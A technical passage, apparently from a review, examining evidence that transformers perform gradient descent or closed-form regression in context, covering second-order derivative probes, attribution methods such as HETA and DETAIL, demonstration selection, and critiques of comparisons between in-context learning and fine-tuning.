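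Some models can solve regression without iterating. For a line through the origin with one input variable, the least-squares weight is $\sum_i x_iy_i\big/\sum_i x_i^2$. Gradient descent approximates the division by repeated multiplication and addition, but layer normalisation divides directly. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) finds that a trained transformer mostly uses this shortcut on a very simple regression task. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) extends the work to masked linear attention, in which tokens can't attend to later ones. It finds the closed-form solution in a model trained with a penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero.

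These results change how we should read the comparisons of 2022 and 2023. The one-layer result still holds, supported by a theorem and matching weights. For deeper standard transformers, the safer claim is that they approximate least squares or ridge regression on familiar data. Earlier constructions don't show which algorithm these models use, because constructions exist for several algorithms. For example, *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can approximate ridge regression to any desired accuracy.

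### Softmax attention and kernel gradient descent

Language models mostly use softmax attention, so a softmax version of the one-layer result would be more relevant to them. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) provides one for classification. In its task, points lie on a sphere, and each belongs to the class of the nearest of several hidden reference points, which change with every prompt. The model is one single-head attention layer with no MLP.

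Their explanation uses kernel gradient descent, which changes a function directly instead of a list of weights. A kernel $k(x_i,x)$ measures how similar two inputs are. If the learner starts with no preference among the classes and takes one gradient step on the usual classification loss, the scores for the classes become

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i y_i\,k(x_i,x),$$

where $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Each demonstration raises the score of its own class, and similar demonstrations count for more.

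For inputs of unit length, the Gaussian kernel equals a constant times $\exp(x_i\cdot x/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how far similarity extends. Softmax attention uses the same exponentials but divides them by their sum. Dragutinović and colleagues treat this division as part of the step size, which therefore depends on the demonstrations and the query. The step is smaller when many demonstrations lie near the query.

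They tested the account with the same sensitivity measures as von Oswald and colleagues, adapted to several classes. With five classes, 100 demonstrations and five-dimensional inputs, the trained softmax layer very closely matched one such step after they fitted two numbers, the overall step size and the kernel width. A linear attention layer also matched one step of ordinary gradient descent for classification.

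Further comparisons tested the effects of step size and width. Kernel gradient descent with a fixed step size and a well-chosen width was about as accurate as the softmax layer, but its loss was higher because it was less confident in its answers. A softmax layer with a fixed, poorly chosen width did considerably worse. A major part of the benefit of training therefore came from learning the width, which controls how much weight less similar examples receive.

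However, calling this gradient descent is a matter of interpretation. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the scores into a weighted average of the labels, which is softmax smoothing multiplied by a constant. The sensitivity test therefore compares a trained softmax layer with a simpler one that has two adjustable numbers. Agreement shows that training reduces the layer to this simple form, but it can't distinguish kernel gradient descent from smoothing, because both compute the same function. As in Ren and Liu's theorem, each query also needs its own training step.

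Training also produced a less common strategy, which the paper calls elimination. The layer attends to the most distant demonstrations and rules out their labels, instead of attending to similar ones and copying their labels. So even on one task with one architecture, the finding for a typical model may not hold for every model.

For regression, *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* mentions two results about layers with several softmax heads. In one, the trained heads approximate a gradient step with a bias correction, while in the other, training leads to ridge regression over features shared by all tasks. Adding heads lets softmax attention do more than average labels, but the algorithm again depends on the set-up.

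### The role of the training task

Training rewarded all of these models for solving regression or classification problems from a prompt. Garg and colleagues, for example, used no text in training. So it is unsurprising that the forward pass contains a procedure for solving these problems, and the experiments mainly help to identify which one.

Even small changes in training can change the procedure a transformer learns. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a transformer to imitate ordinary gradient descent on a classification problem and proves that it instead learns normalised gradient descent, a variant that rescales the gradient. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026), models that write out intermediate steps before answering perform several gradient steps after learning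 from a gradient-descent teacher. With further training on the true regression weights, they switch to a faster method that carries part of each step into the next.

Language models learn to predict text, in which demonstrations of a task appear only occasionally and the labels are words. They have neither a gradient-descent teacher nor millions of prompts drawn from one family of functions. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Whether the results carry over to pretrained models has to be tested on those models.

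## Second-order measurements on pretrained language models

The most direct test would measure a pretrained model's mixed derivatives on an ordinary few-shot prompt and compare them with the predicted signatures. Researchers have proposed this test, but no published study appears to have carried it out.

Two related studies take second derivatives of language models, but on text without demonstrations. A third studies demonstrations, but takes second derivatives of a much simpler model that stands in for the language model.

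### How to compute the mixed derivatives

The measurement needs a single number that represents the model's answer. For the film-review prompt, a good choice is the logit difference $s$, which is the model's raw score for "positive" minus its raw score for "negative". Probabilities are a worse choice because converting scores to probabilities creates mixed derivatives of its own. With only two possible answers, the probability of "positive" is $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. If $a$ is one number in the query's embeddings and $b$ is one number in a demonstration's, then

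$$\frac{\partial^2\log p}{\partial a\,\partial b}=(1-p)\,\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial a\,\partial b}-p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial b}.$$

If the query and the demonstration contribute separately to the score, so that $s=a+b$, they don't interact and the first term is zero. But the log-probability still has a mixed derivative of −0.25 at $p=0.5$.

The derivatives are again with respect to embeddings. A prompt of 500 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding has about two million variables, so its full Hessian has about four trillion entries and would fill 17 terabytes at 32-bit precision. As in MAML, a program can avoid the full matrix by computing a Hessian-vector product for a chosen direction $v$,

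$$Hv=\nabla_E\,(v\cdot\nabla_E\,s),$$

where $E$ stands for all the prompt's embeddings. It computes the ordinary gradient, takes the dot product with $v$ and differentiates the result again. This costs a few times as much as one gradient.

The choice of $v$ determines what $Hv$ measures. To study the label of demonstration $i$, let $v$ be the embedding of "negative" minus the embedding of "positive" at that label's position, and zero everywhere else. The entries of $Hv$ at the query's tokens then measure how the model's sensitivity to the query changes as the label moves towards "negative", which is the language-model version of $\partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial y_i$. The entries at the other labels' positions give the second derivatives between labels, which help reveal a choice among known tasks. A prompt with 16 demonstrations needs only 16 products, one per label.

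### Practical obstacles

Memory is the first difficulty, because the program must keep intermediate results from both the forward pass and the first backward pass. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) computed second derivatives in four pretrained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They needed 53 gigabytes of GPU memory to process eight 1,024-token texts at a time with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

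Two of their methods for saving memory would cause problems for a few-shot probe. The first splits a long text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, which loses any interaction between a query and a demonstration that never share a window. The second, which they used for the 70-billion-parameter model, computes second-order terms only in the last six layers, so it would miss much of the effect if the model combines the demonstrations with the query in earlier layers.

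Fast attention code is another obstacle, because it fuses the steps of attention into one routine with a hand-written gradient that often doesn't support second derivatives. Researchers then have to use ordinary attention code, which is slower and stores a matrix whose size grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Rounding errors can also swamp a small second derivative, because language models usually run with 16-bit numbers, which keep only about three significant digits in common formats. Pramanik and colleagues offer a Gauss–Newton approximation as a more stable option. It ignores the network's own second derivatives, so it drops the first term in the formula above and keeps the second. Only the first term can show that a demonstration changes the model's response to the query, so the approximation would make this probe useless, even though it is reasonable for ranking important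 words.

Most directions in embedding space correspond to no real text. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) shows that embeddings give much more freedom than words do. If certain Jacobians are invertible, then for any small change to the prompt's internal states at a later layer, some change to the input embeddings has the same first-order effect on the first answer token. A derivative in an arbitrary direction may therefore describe a state that no sentence could produce. Using the difference between two real words' embeddings as the direction helps, but the points between them are still not words.

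The equivalence also holds only for first derivatives. Second derivatives taken at a later layer differ from those taken at the embeddings because the layers in between are nonlinear. Researchers would have to choose the layer in advance, since otherwise they could search for one that gives the result they expect.

### Checking the derivatives with real text

Swapping words provides a check that never leaves real text. Let $s(x,y)$ be the logit difference for a query $x$ and a demonstration label $y$. The researcher changes the label to $y'$, changes a word in the query to get $x'$, and runs all four combinations:

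$$\Delta=s(x',y')-s(x',y)-s(x,y')+s(x,y).$$

If the label has the same effect on both queries, $\Delta$ is zero. For small changes, $\Delta$ is close to $u^\top Hv$, where $u$ and $v$ are the changes to the query's and the label's embeddings. For larger changes, the two can differ. In the earlier worked example, if the first label rises by 1 and the query moves from $(1,2)$ to $(1,3)$, the mixed derivative gives an estimate of −0.105 for the softmax smoother, but the true $\Delta$ is −0.072. For one gradient step from zero, the estimate is always exact, because the answer is linear in the label and linear in the query.

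The swap needs four forward passes and no second derivatives or special attention code. But it tests only one pair of changes at a time, whereas one Hessian-vector product covers every token of the query. A sensible study would use derivatives to search for interactions and swaps to confirm them. It should also test some pairs whose derivatives are near zero, since a saturated softmax can make the derivatives small even when the effect is real.

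Removing a whole demonstration is a cruder check because it shortens the prompt, shifts the position of everything that follows and changes the label balance. The model's answer may therefore change for reasons unrelated to what it learned from the demonstration. Replacing the demonstration with another of the same length avoids some of these problems.

### Interactions between words in a text classifier

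Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, developed a way to measure interactions that also copes with saturation. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method that credits each input with part of the output. Integrated Gradients moves from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradient along the way. Janizek and colleagues apply it twice, which asks how much input $j$ contributed to the credit of input $i$. For two different inputs the result, called Integrated Hessians, is

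$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

The values for all pairs, including each input paired with itself, add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline. For example, if $f=x_1x_2$, the baseline is zero and both inputs are 2, then the output is 4 and each of the four values $\Gamma_{11},\Gamma_{12},\Gamma_{21},\Gamma_{22}$ is 1. The method therefore attributes half of the output to the two inputs separately, even though neither has any effect when the other is zero. The values depend on the path and the baseline as well as on the function.

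Averaging along a path helps where the Hessian at a single point is zero. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on exclusive-or, whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network had saturated at all four input combinations, so its Hessian was zero at each. Integrated Hessians still gave a negative interaction between the inputs. ReLU, a common activation function, is flat on one side of zero and a straight line on the other, so ordinary ReLU networks have no second derivatives to measure. The team therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation after training. Most current language models already use smooth activation functions.

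In their language experiment, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, to classify film reviews, and it reached 90.7% accuracy. Given "this movie was not bad", it predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and the words "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network predicted a negative review with 97.6% confidence and mostly showed negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". Second derivatives can therefore show how a transformer combines words, which the first-order scores for individual words did not.

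However, DistilBERT had learned the task by changing its weights, and its input contained no demonstrations. Applying Integrated Hessians to a few-shot prompt would also require a baseline. An all-zero baseline would change the demonstrations and the query together, along a path far from the embeddings of any text. A better baseline might be the same prompt with one label and one query word swapped. The $\Delta$ of the previous subsection is the integral of the mixed derivatives over the region between its four prompts.

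### Hessians in large language models

HETA is the closest successor for large language models. It scores how much each token of a text contributed to the model's next token. The score combines the attention paths from the token to the answer, the change in the predicted probabilities when the token is masked, and a curvature term,

$$S_i\approx\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big\lVert\Pi_iH\,\Pi_i r_k\big\rVert_1 .$$

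$H$ is the Hessian of the answer's log-probability with respect to the embeddings. Each $r_k$ is a vector of random signs, and $\Pi_i$ keeps only token $i$'s entries. The formula therefore measures how a token's effect changes when that same token changes.

The calculation nearly produces the missing probe. The product $H\,\Pi_i r_k$ includes entries for the mixed derivatives between token $i$ and every other token, but the second $\Pi_i$ discards them. On a few-shot prompt, one could choose $i$ to be a demonstration's label and keep the query's entries without extra computation. It would also be better to replace the log-probability with a logit difference, for the reason given above.

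Pramanik and colleagues had a different aim and did not test few-shot prompts. They used stories, biographies, sentences with distracting material, and 2,000 paragraphs that each combined part of a story, a science passage, and a question about the science.

The curvature term was informative but unstable. In a test that moved evidence into a distracting text, HETA ranked at least one evidence token in its top five 86% of the time, compared with 77% without the curvature term. When the researchers added a little noise to the embeddings, the curvature term alone varied more than three times as much as the full score. That instability would matter even more for a probe that has to match a predicted pattern of derivatives.

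Some of the published numbers are also hard to interpret. HETA's score for concentrating on the science passage is defined as the difference between two shares of the same total, so it cannot exceed 1. The paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10, so the experiments must have used another scale.

Much recent work on long prompts uses first derivatives. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) studies prompts that ask a model to process many items at once. It multiplies each input by its gradient to see which positions matter. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the resulting profiles across positions kept a similar shape in four versions of the prompt even though accuracy changed, so a first-order profile may miss what makes one prompt work better than another.

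### DETAIL's internal regression

*DETAIL* works with real few-shot prompts and uses a Hessian. It assumes that the language model solves a ridge regression inside its hidden states, then calculates how much each demonstration would influence that regression's answer.

The method runs the prompt through the model once. For each demonstration it takes the hidden state $h_i$ from a middle layer, at the last token before the label. In the film-review prompt this is the colon after "Sentiment". The choice rests on earlier findings that information flows from the input words to the label position. DETAIL then fits ridge weights $\beta$, with penalty $\lambda$, that predict the labels from these hidden states. For a single numerical label, each demonstration has the loss

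$$L_i(\beta)=(h_i^\top\beta-y_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

Apart from constant factors, the gradient of this loss is $g_i=h_i(h_i^\top\beta-y_i)+\lambda\beta$. The method uses $K+\lambda I$ as the Hessian of the whole regression, where $K=\sum_ih_ih_i^\top$. With the query's gradient $g_q$ defined in the same way, the influence of demonstration $i$ on the query is

$$\mathcal I_i=g_q^\top\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,g_i .$$

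A positive score means that giving the demonstration more weight would reduce the loss on the query.

In the worked example, let the hidden states be the inputs and $\lambda=1$. The regression predicts 3. If the correct answer is 4, the scores are −0.32 for the first demonstration and 0.24 for the second. Giving the second demonstration more weight would raise the prediction, which is too low. The first demonstration's label does not affect the prediction for this query, so its score comes entirely from the penalty, which the formula includes in both losses.

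The formula uses the query's correct label, so to choose demonstrations for new queries, DETAIL sums the scores over a separate set of labelled examples. It also computes self-influence, the effect of a demonstration on its own loss, which helps find wrong labels. Inverting the matrix is the slow step, so the method can compress the hidden states with a random projection, for instance from 4,096 numbers to 1,000. This made the calculation about ten times faster on a 7-billion-parameter model.

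#### Tests on digits and text

The experiments replaced all labels with letters from A to E. A model given the labels "positive" and "negative" may recognise a familiar task and ignore the demonstrations, but it can only learn that A means "negative" from the prompt. Using letters makes the experiments a cleaner test of learning but also less typical, because most prompts use meaningful labels.

The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a small transformer on prompts in which each token held an image of a 0 or a 1 and its letter. The letters changed from prompt to prompt, so the model couldn't memorise them. In one example with nine demonstrations, removing the five with the highest scores took away most of the zeros and made the model misclassify a zero. Removing the five with the lowest scores instead left three zeros, and the model answered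 correctly. Over 1,013 prompts, accuracy also fell faster when the researchers removed high-scoring demonstrations first. A measure of similarity between images could have produced the same pattern, because the helpful demonstrations were often images of the same digit.

The next tests used the pretrained models Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b on four text classification tasks. Each prompt had 20 demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-13b after the researchers removed 10 of them.

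| Task | Ten highest scores removed | Ten random removed | Ten lowest scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 57.0% | 57.5% | 70.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 65.5% | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 63.5% | 69.0% | 79.5% |
| AG News (topic) | 26.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

Giving demonstrations wrong labels had a similar effect. On AG News, accuracy fell to 17.5% with wrong labels on the ten highest-scoring demonstrations, and to 56.5% with wrong labels on the ten lowest-scoring. The scores therefore identify demonstrations that matter to the answer, but computing them requires the query's correct label.

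Self-influence doesn't need that label. The researchers gave four of the 20 demonstrations wrong labels and ranked all 20 by self-influence. This found the wrong labels much sooner than removing each demonstration in turn and measuring the change in loss, which did little better than chance. With Vicuna-7b, they also used self-influence to reorder the demonstrations. When three labels were wrong, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 68.5% on Subj, from 60.7% to 63.0% on SST-2 and from 55.3% to 58.2% on Rotten Tomatoes. But the best ordering rule differed between tasks, and the researchers chose it after seeing how the position of a wrong label affected accuracy.

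The scores also helped the researchers choose which demonstrations to discard before they saw the test queries. They dropped 10 of 20 demonstrations and tested the rest on 120 new queries. Accuracy on SST-2 was 60.7% with DETAIL and 46.9% with random removal. Integrated Gradients was no better than random removal, at 45.8%, and took 458 seconds on one GPU, compared with about five for DETAIL.

#### Whose Hessian it is

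The Hessian in DETAIL is that of the ridge regression the method assumes. The method uses only the language model's hidden states and takes no first or second derivatives of the model. The formula would therefore give every demonstration a score even if the later layers did nothing like ridge regression.

The scores could be useful in that case too. Similar texts tend to have similar hidden states, so a regression on those states will flag a demonstration whose label differs from those of its neighbours. Such a demonstration would also harm a model that averages the labels of similar examples, or one that uses the labels to recognise a task.

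Some of DETAIL's own results suggest that the scores measure the quality of the demonstrations more than one model's algorithm:

- Scores from Vicuna-7b also worked for GPT-3.5, a different and more capable model. When the researchers kept ten of 20 demonstrations, GPT-3.5's accuracy was on average 17.9 percentage points higher with DETAIL's selection than with a random one.
- Averaging the hidden states with embeddings from a separate BERT model improved the selection on three of the four tasks. BERT plays no part in the language model's answer, so its embeddings cannot be part of the model's internal regression. On Subj and SST-2, though, BERT's embeddings alone were little better than random, so the language model's own states do add something.
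- The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 for the removal tests and to $10^{-9}$ for finding wrong labels. A regression inside the model would have its own penalty, which wouldn't depend on what someone wanted to use the scores for.

DETAIL's explanation fits other results better. The gap between the effects of removing helpful and unhelpful demonstrations was wider in Llama-2-13b than in Vicuna-7b, and DETAIL attributes this to the larger model having a better internal optimiser. Results were inconsistent for Mamba-2.8b, a model without attention, and DETAIL suggests that it may be too small. Both explanations are possible, but larger models may also have more informative hidden states.

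A test of the mechanism would compare the regression with the language model directly. With $\lambda$ and the layer fixed in advance, the regression should predict the model's answers to new queries, including its mistakes, and how much each answer changes when a label changes. DETAIL instead evaluates its scores by changes in accuracy, which is the right test for a selection tool but provides much less evidence about how the model learns.

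### Selecting demonstrations with first-order gradients

Two methods from 2025 do differentiate a language model, but only once. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* uses the gradient to predict how a model would respond to prompts that nobody has run. It starts with an anchor prompt containing demonstrations $S_0$ and approximates the output for other demonstrations $S$ by

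$$f(S,x)\approx f(S_0,x)+\nabla_\phi f(S_0,x)\cdot\big(\phi(S,x)-\phi(S_0,x)\big),$$

where $\phi$ lists the embeddings of the demonstrations and the query $x$. The version called ICL-GradRE estimates the loss for hundreds of random sets of demonstrations this way. It then picks the demonstrations whose sets had the lowest average loss.

The paper reports an error mostly below 1% for its linear approximation of the output, but this does not show that second derivatives hardly matter on few-shot prompts. The figure is a squared relative error. For DeepSeek-7B it ranged from 0.21% for similar prompts to 1.40% for more distant ones, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5% to 12%. The paper also divides the error by the size of the output, not by how much the output changed. If the output barely changes between prompts, even predicting no change would give a small error.

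The third reason bears most directly on the probe. The approximation changes the demonstrations but keeps the query fixed, and the method computes a new gradient for every query. A mixed derivative between query and demonstration makes these gradients differ from each other, and the approximation can be accurate however much they differ. The differences would in fact give a cheap estimate of the missing measurement:

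$$\nabla_D f(D,x')-\nabla_D f(D,x)\approx\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial D\,\partial x}\,(x'-x).$$

$D$ is the demonstrations' embeddings, and $x$ and $x'$ are two similar queries. This needs no second backward pass and works with fused attention code. The paper computes suitable gradients for many queries but uses them only to estimate losses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, hypothesize that in-context learning and fine-tuning need similar data. Their method, CLG, puts a short prefix of adjustable embeddings in front of each query, in place of demonstrations, and trains the prefix on the whole training set with the model's weights frozen. CLG records each example's gradient with respect to the prefix before training and after each of ten rounds. It then searches for a small set of examples whose average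 gradient matches that of the full set. They select the examples with a small model and use them as demonstrations for a larger one.

| | ICL-GradRE | CLG |
|---|---|---|
| What it differentiates | The model's output | The loss on each training example |
| With respect to | Embeddings of an anchor prompt | Embeddings of a trained prefix |
| Demonstrations chosen | 3 to 8 | 4 to 128 |
| Result | F1 score of 91.6% on SST-2 with DeepSeek-7B (random choice: 76.9%) | Average score of 58.9% on nine datasets with Llama3-70B and 128 demonstrations (random choice: 54.0%) |
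| Cost | 0.1 GPU-hours for a coin-flip reasoning task | 30 to 40 GPU-hours for 50,000 training examples |

The compute requirements were measured on different tasks and hardware, so they allow only a rough comparison. ICL-GradRE needs little compute, equivalent to about three forward passes over the training set for each anchor prompt. It also did well on reasoning tasks, scoring 80.1% on modular addition, compared with 67.5% for the best competing method. Its advantage was small on SST-2, where the best competing method reached 90.4%.

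CLG's advantage over random selection varies widely between tasks. With Qwen2.5-72B, CLG reached 77.3% accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 58.2% for random selection. On a commonsense question set, the two differed by a quarter of a percentage point. The gains were also smaller on five proprietary models, at about 1.3 to 2.3 points, and mostly shrank when the prompt held 1,024 demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, even a random selection probably covers what the task requires.

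Zhang and colleagues also reversed their method, choosing examples whose average gradient was as far as possible from that of the full set. Performance fell, sometimes well below random selection, so matching the gradients matters. But the matched sets also had a more representative balance of labels than random sets, and the reversed method probably upsets this balance. The resulting label imbalance could explain part of the effect on classification tasks.

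Their closest test of the hypothesis was to train a prefix for Qwen2.5-3B on the 128 examples each method chose. Sets that worked better for this training also tended to work better as demonstrations, especially in tasks with open-ended answers. This supports the idea that prefix training and in-context learning benefit from similar examples. The two could still use different algorithms, since clear and representative examples should help almost any learner.

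## Comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning inside the model

In-context learning and fine-tuning can both improve a model's performance using the same examples but work differently inside the model. To compare them, researchers can fine-tune a language model on the demonstrations and check whether its activations change as they do when the demonstrations are in the prompt. Dai and colleagues ran this experiment to support their theory that attention acts as a weight update. Their results are the best-known evidence that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning in pretrained models.

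### The experiment

Dai and colleagues used two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification datasets. Four of the datasets were SST-2, SST-5, Subj and AG News. The other two were MR, another set of film reviews, and CB, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another. They tested each model without demonstrations, with up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, and without demonstrations after fine-tuning on the same examples.

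The fine-tuning setup matched in-context learning as closely as possible. Demonstrations in a prompt influence the query by adding keys and values to the attention layers, so the fine-tuning changed only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. Training made a single pass through the demonstrations in prompt order, with one gradient step for each. The training text used the same template as the prompt, and the loss covered every token in that text, not just the label.

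Dai and colleagues list four properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share: both perform gradient descent, use the same examples, process them in the same order and act on attention. The first is the claim they wanted to test, and the other three hold largely because they set up the fine-tuning that way.

Even in the linear approximation, the two updates have different forms. The update from the prompt was $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}=W_VX'(W_KX')^{\top}$, where $X'$ stands for the demonstration tokens. With $X$ for the query's own tokens, the update from fine-tuning is

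$$\Delta W_{\text{FT}}=(W_V+\Delta W_V)\,XX^{\top}(W_K+\Delta W_K)^{\top}-W_VXX^{\top}W_K^{\top}.$$

In-context learning applies the original matrices to the demonstration tokens. In fine-tuning, the demonstrations appear only through the changes $\Delta W_V$ and $\Delta W_K$, which act on the query's own tokens. The algebra does not imply that the two are equal, so only measurements can show how similar they are.

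The team used validation data to choose the demonstrations from seven random sets and the fine-tuning learning rate from 36 candidates. The best learning rates for the smaller model ranged from 0.00016 on SST-5 to 0.2 on AG News. If the forward pass carried out the same fine-tuning, its step size would have to vary more than a thousandfold between tasks, without any validation data to set it.

### The accuracy gap

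Fine-tuning improved accuracy much less than putting the same examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | 1.3B: zero-shot | 1.3B: fine-tuned | 1.3B: in context | 2.7B: zero-shot | 2.7B: fine-tuned | 2.7B: in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 70.5% | 73.9% | 92.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 95.0% |
| SST-5 | 39.3% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 35.9% | 39.1% | 46.5% |
| MR | 65.9% | 73.0% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 80.0% | 91.3% |
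| Subj | 72.6% | 77.8% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| AG News | 46.3% | 65.3% | 79.2% | 39.8% | 65.7% | 80.3% |
| CB | 37.5% | 55.4% | 57.1% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 55.4% |
| Average | 55.4% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 54.4% | 67.5% | 76.5% |

On SST-2, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and the prompt raised it by 22.2. Fine-tuning was more accurate than the prompt only on CB with the larger model, where it got one more of the 56 queries right.

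If in-context learning computed the same function as this fine-tuning procedure, the two would give the same answers and so have the same accuracy. The accuracy gap therefore rules out strict equivalence without any comparison inside the model. The two methods might still push the model in a similar direction, with the prompt having a larger or more precise effect. More training steps might close the gap, but in-context learning would then match a longer procedure that Dai and colleagues did not test.

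A single gradient step is also much less effective than a prompt in a newer model. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B on questions about a passage. The model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in its prompt, but only 47.3% after one gradient step on the passage. They had already trained the model briefly on the question format, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the difference.

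They then looked for starting weights from which one step would work better, differentiating through the step as in MAML. This raised accuracy to 58.6%, or to 72.0% when the step changed only a small set of added weights. So a gradient step can replace more of the prompt if the weights were specially trained for it, but ordinary training does not seem to produce such weights. The evidence about in-context learning is indirect, because the prompts contained passages rather than demonstrations.

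Fine-tuning sometimes matches or outperforms in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on artificial languages with known grammars. Fine-tuning did better on text like the training examples, and the two did equally well on text from a different distribution. Their inductive biases, the kinds of rule they tend to favour, were similar at first but became less similar as both learned the language better. By contrast, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) finds that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly from the same data, with some exceptions. A difference in either direction is evidence against strict equivalence.

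### Four measures of similarity

Dai and colleagues used four measures to look for a looser resemblance. The first is the percentage of queries that in-context learning got right, among those that fine-tuning got right and the zero-shot model got wrong. It averaged 85.6% for the smaller model and 89.4% for the larger one.

These numbers are less impressive next to the accuracy of in-context learning. On SST-2, the smaller model recovered 91.8% of fine-tuning's corrections, but it was right on 92.7% of all queries. The fairest comparison would be its accuracy on the queries that the zero-shot model missed. The table doesn't give that figure, but it does give a lower bound. The zero-shot model missed 29.5% of queries and in-context learning missed 7.3%, so in-context learning was right on at least 75% of the queries that the zero-shot model missed. Any accurate method would therefore score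 highly on this measure, however it worked.

The measure also excludes queries that only in-context learning corrected. On SST-2, fine-tuning gained about 30 correct answers overall and in-context learning about 194, so the measure probably leaves out most of what the demonstrations changed.

The second measure, SimAOU, compares changes in the attention layers' outputs. Let $h_{\text{ZSL}}$, $h_{\text{ICL}}$ and $h_{\text{FT}}$ be a layer's output at the last token in the three conditions, each rescaled to length one. The score is the cosine similarity

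$$\cos\big(h_{\text{ICL}}-h_{\text{ZSL}},\;h_{\text{FT}}-h_{\text{ZSL}}\big),$$

averaged over layers and queries. It was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, while random changes scored about zero. A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, so the two changes were still close to perpendicular. Chance alone would not produce such a score, but a model that learned by fine-tuning itself in this way should score close to 1.

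The third measure, SimAM, compares attention maps using the last token's attention scores before the softmax. It leaves out the scores for the demonstrations, which the fine-tuned model does not see. The researchers compared the in-context scores with those of the original model and those of the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning raised the average cosine similarity from 0.338 to 0.442 in the smaller model and from 0.355 to 0.434 in the larger one.

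More than half of each increase came from AG News, where similarity rose from 0.152 to 0.496 in the smaller model and from 0.172 to 0.485 in the larger. AG News also had the highest learning rate. Fine-tuning did not change the larger model's score on SST-2 and slightly lowered its score on CB.

The fourth measure compares how in-context learning and fine-tuning rank the demonstration tokens by importance. A fine-tuned model has no demonstrations in its prompt, so Dai and colleagues used the dual form of a trained layer to construct equivalent attention weights. For each training token, they took the dot product of its query vector with that of the last token in the prompt. They then compared the tokens' ranking by these weights with their ranking by in-context attention. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.193 for the smaller model and 0.214 for the larger, so the two methods put a random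 pair of tokens in the same order about 60% of the time. A model that attends to tokens resembling the current one might also do better than chance on this measure.

### How unrelated changes can look alike

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on the 1.3-billion-parameter model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found problems with the measures. They call the claim under test, that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the language model itself, the "strong" correspondence. Von Oswald and colleagues had claimed instead that the forward pass trains a small regression model, so the two claims involve gradient descent on different weights.

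One problem is that SimAOU rescales the attention outputs before subtracting them. Let $z$ be the original zero-shot output. Suppose the demonstrations add a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. In a space with many dimensions, the three vectors are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\lVert z+r\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2+3\lVert z\rVert^2=4\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

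so the new output is twice as long as $z$, and so is $z+r'$. After rescaling, the first change is

$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert},$$

and the second is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both now contain $-z$, which makes them similar:

$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert}=\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot2\lVert z\rVert}=\frac14 .$$

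Without the rescaling, the score would be the cosine between $r$ and $r'$, which is zero.

For example, let $z=(1,0,0)$, $r=(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and $r'=(0,0,\sqrt3)$. The rescaled outputs are about $(0.5,\,0.87,\,0)$ and $(0.5,\,0,\,0.87)$. In both, the first coordinate has dropped from 1 to 0.5, even though it is zero in $r$ and $r'$.

The factor of $\sqrt3$ only keeps the arithmetic simple. If both random changes are $t$ times as long as $z$, the same calculation gives

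$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right),$$

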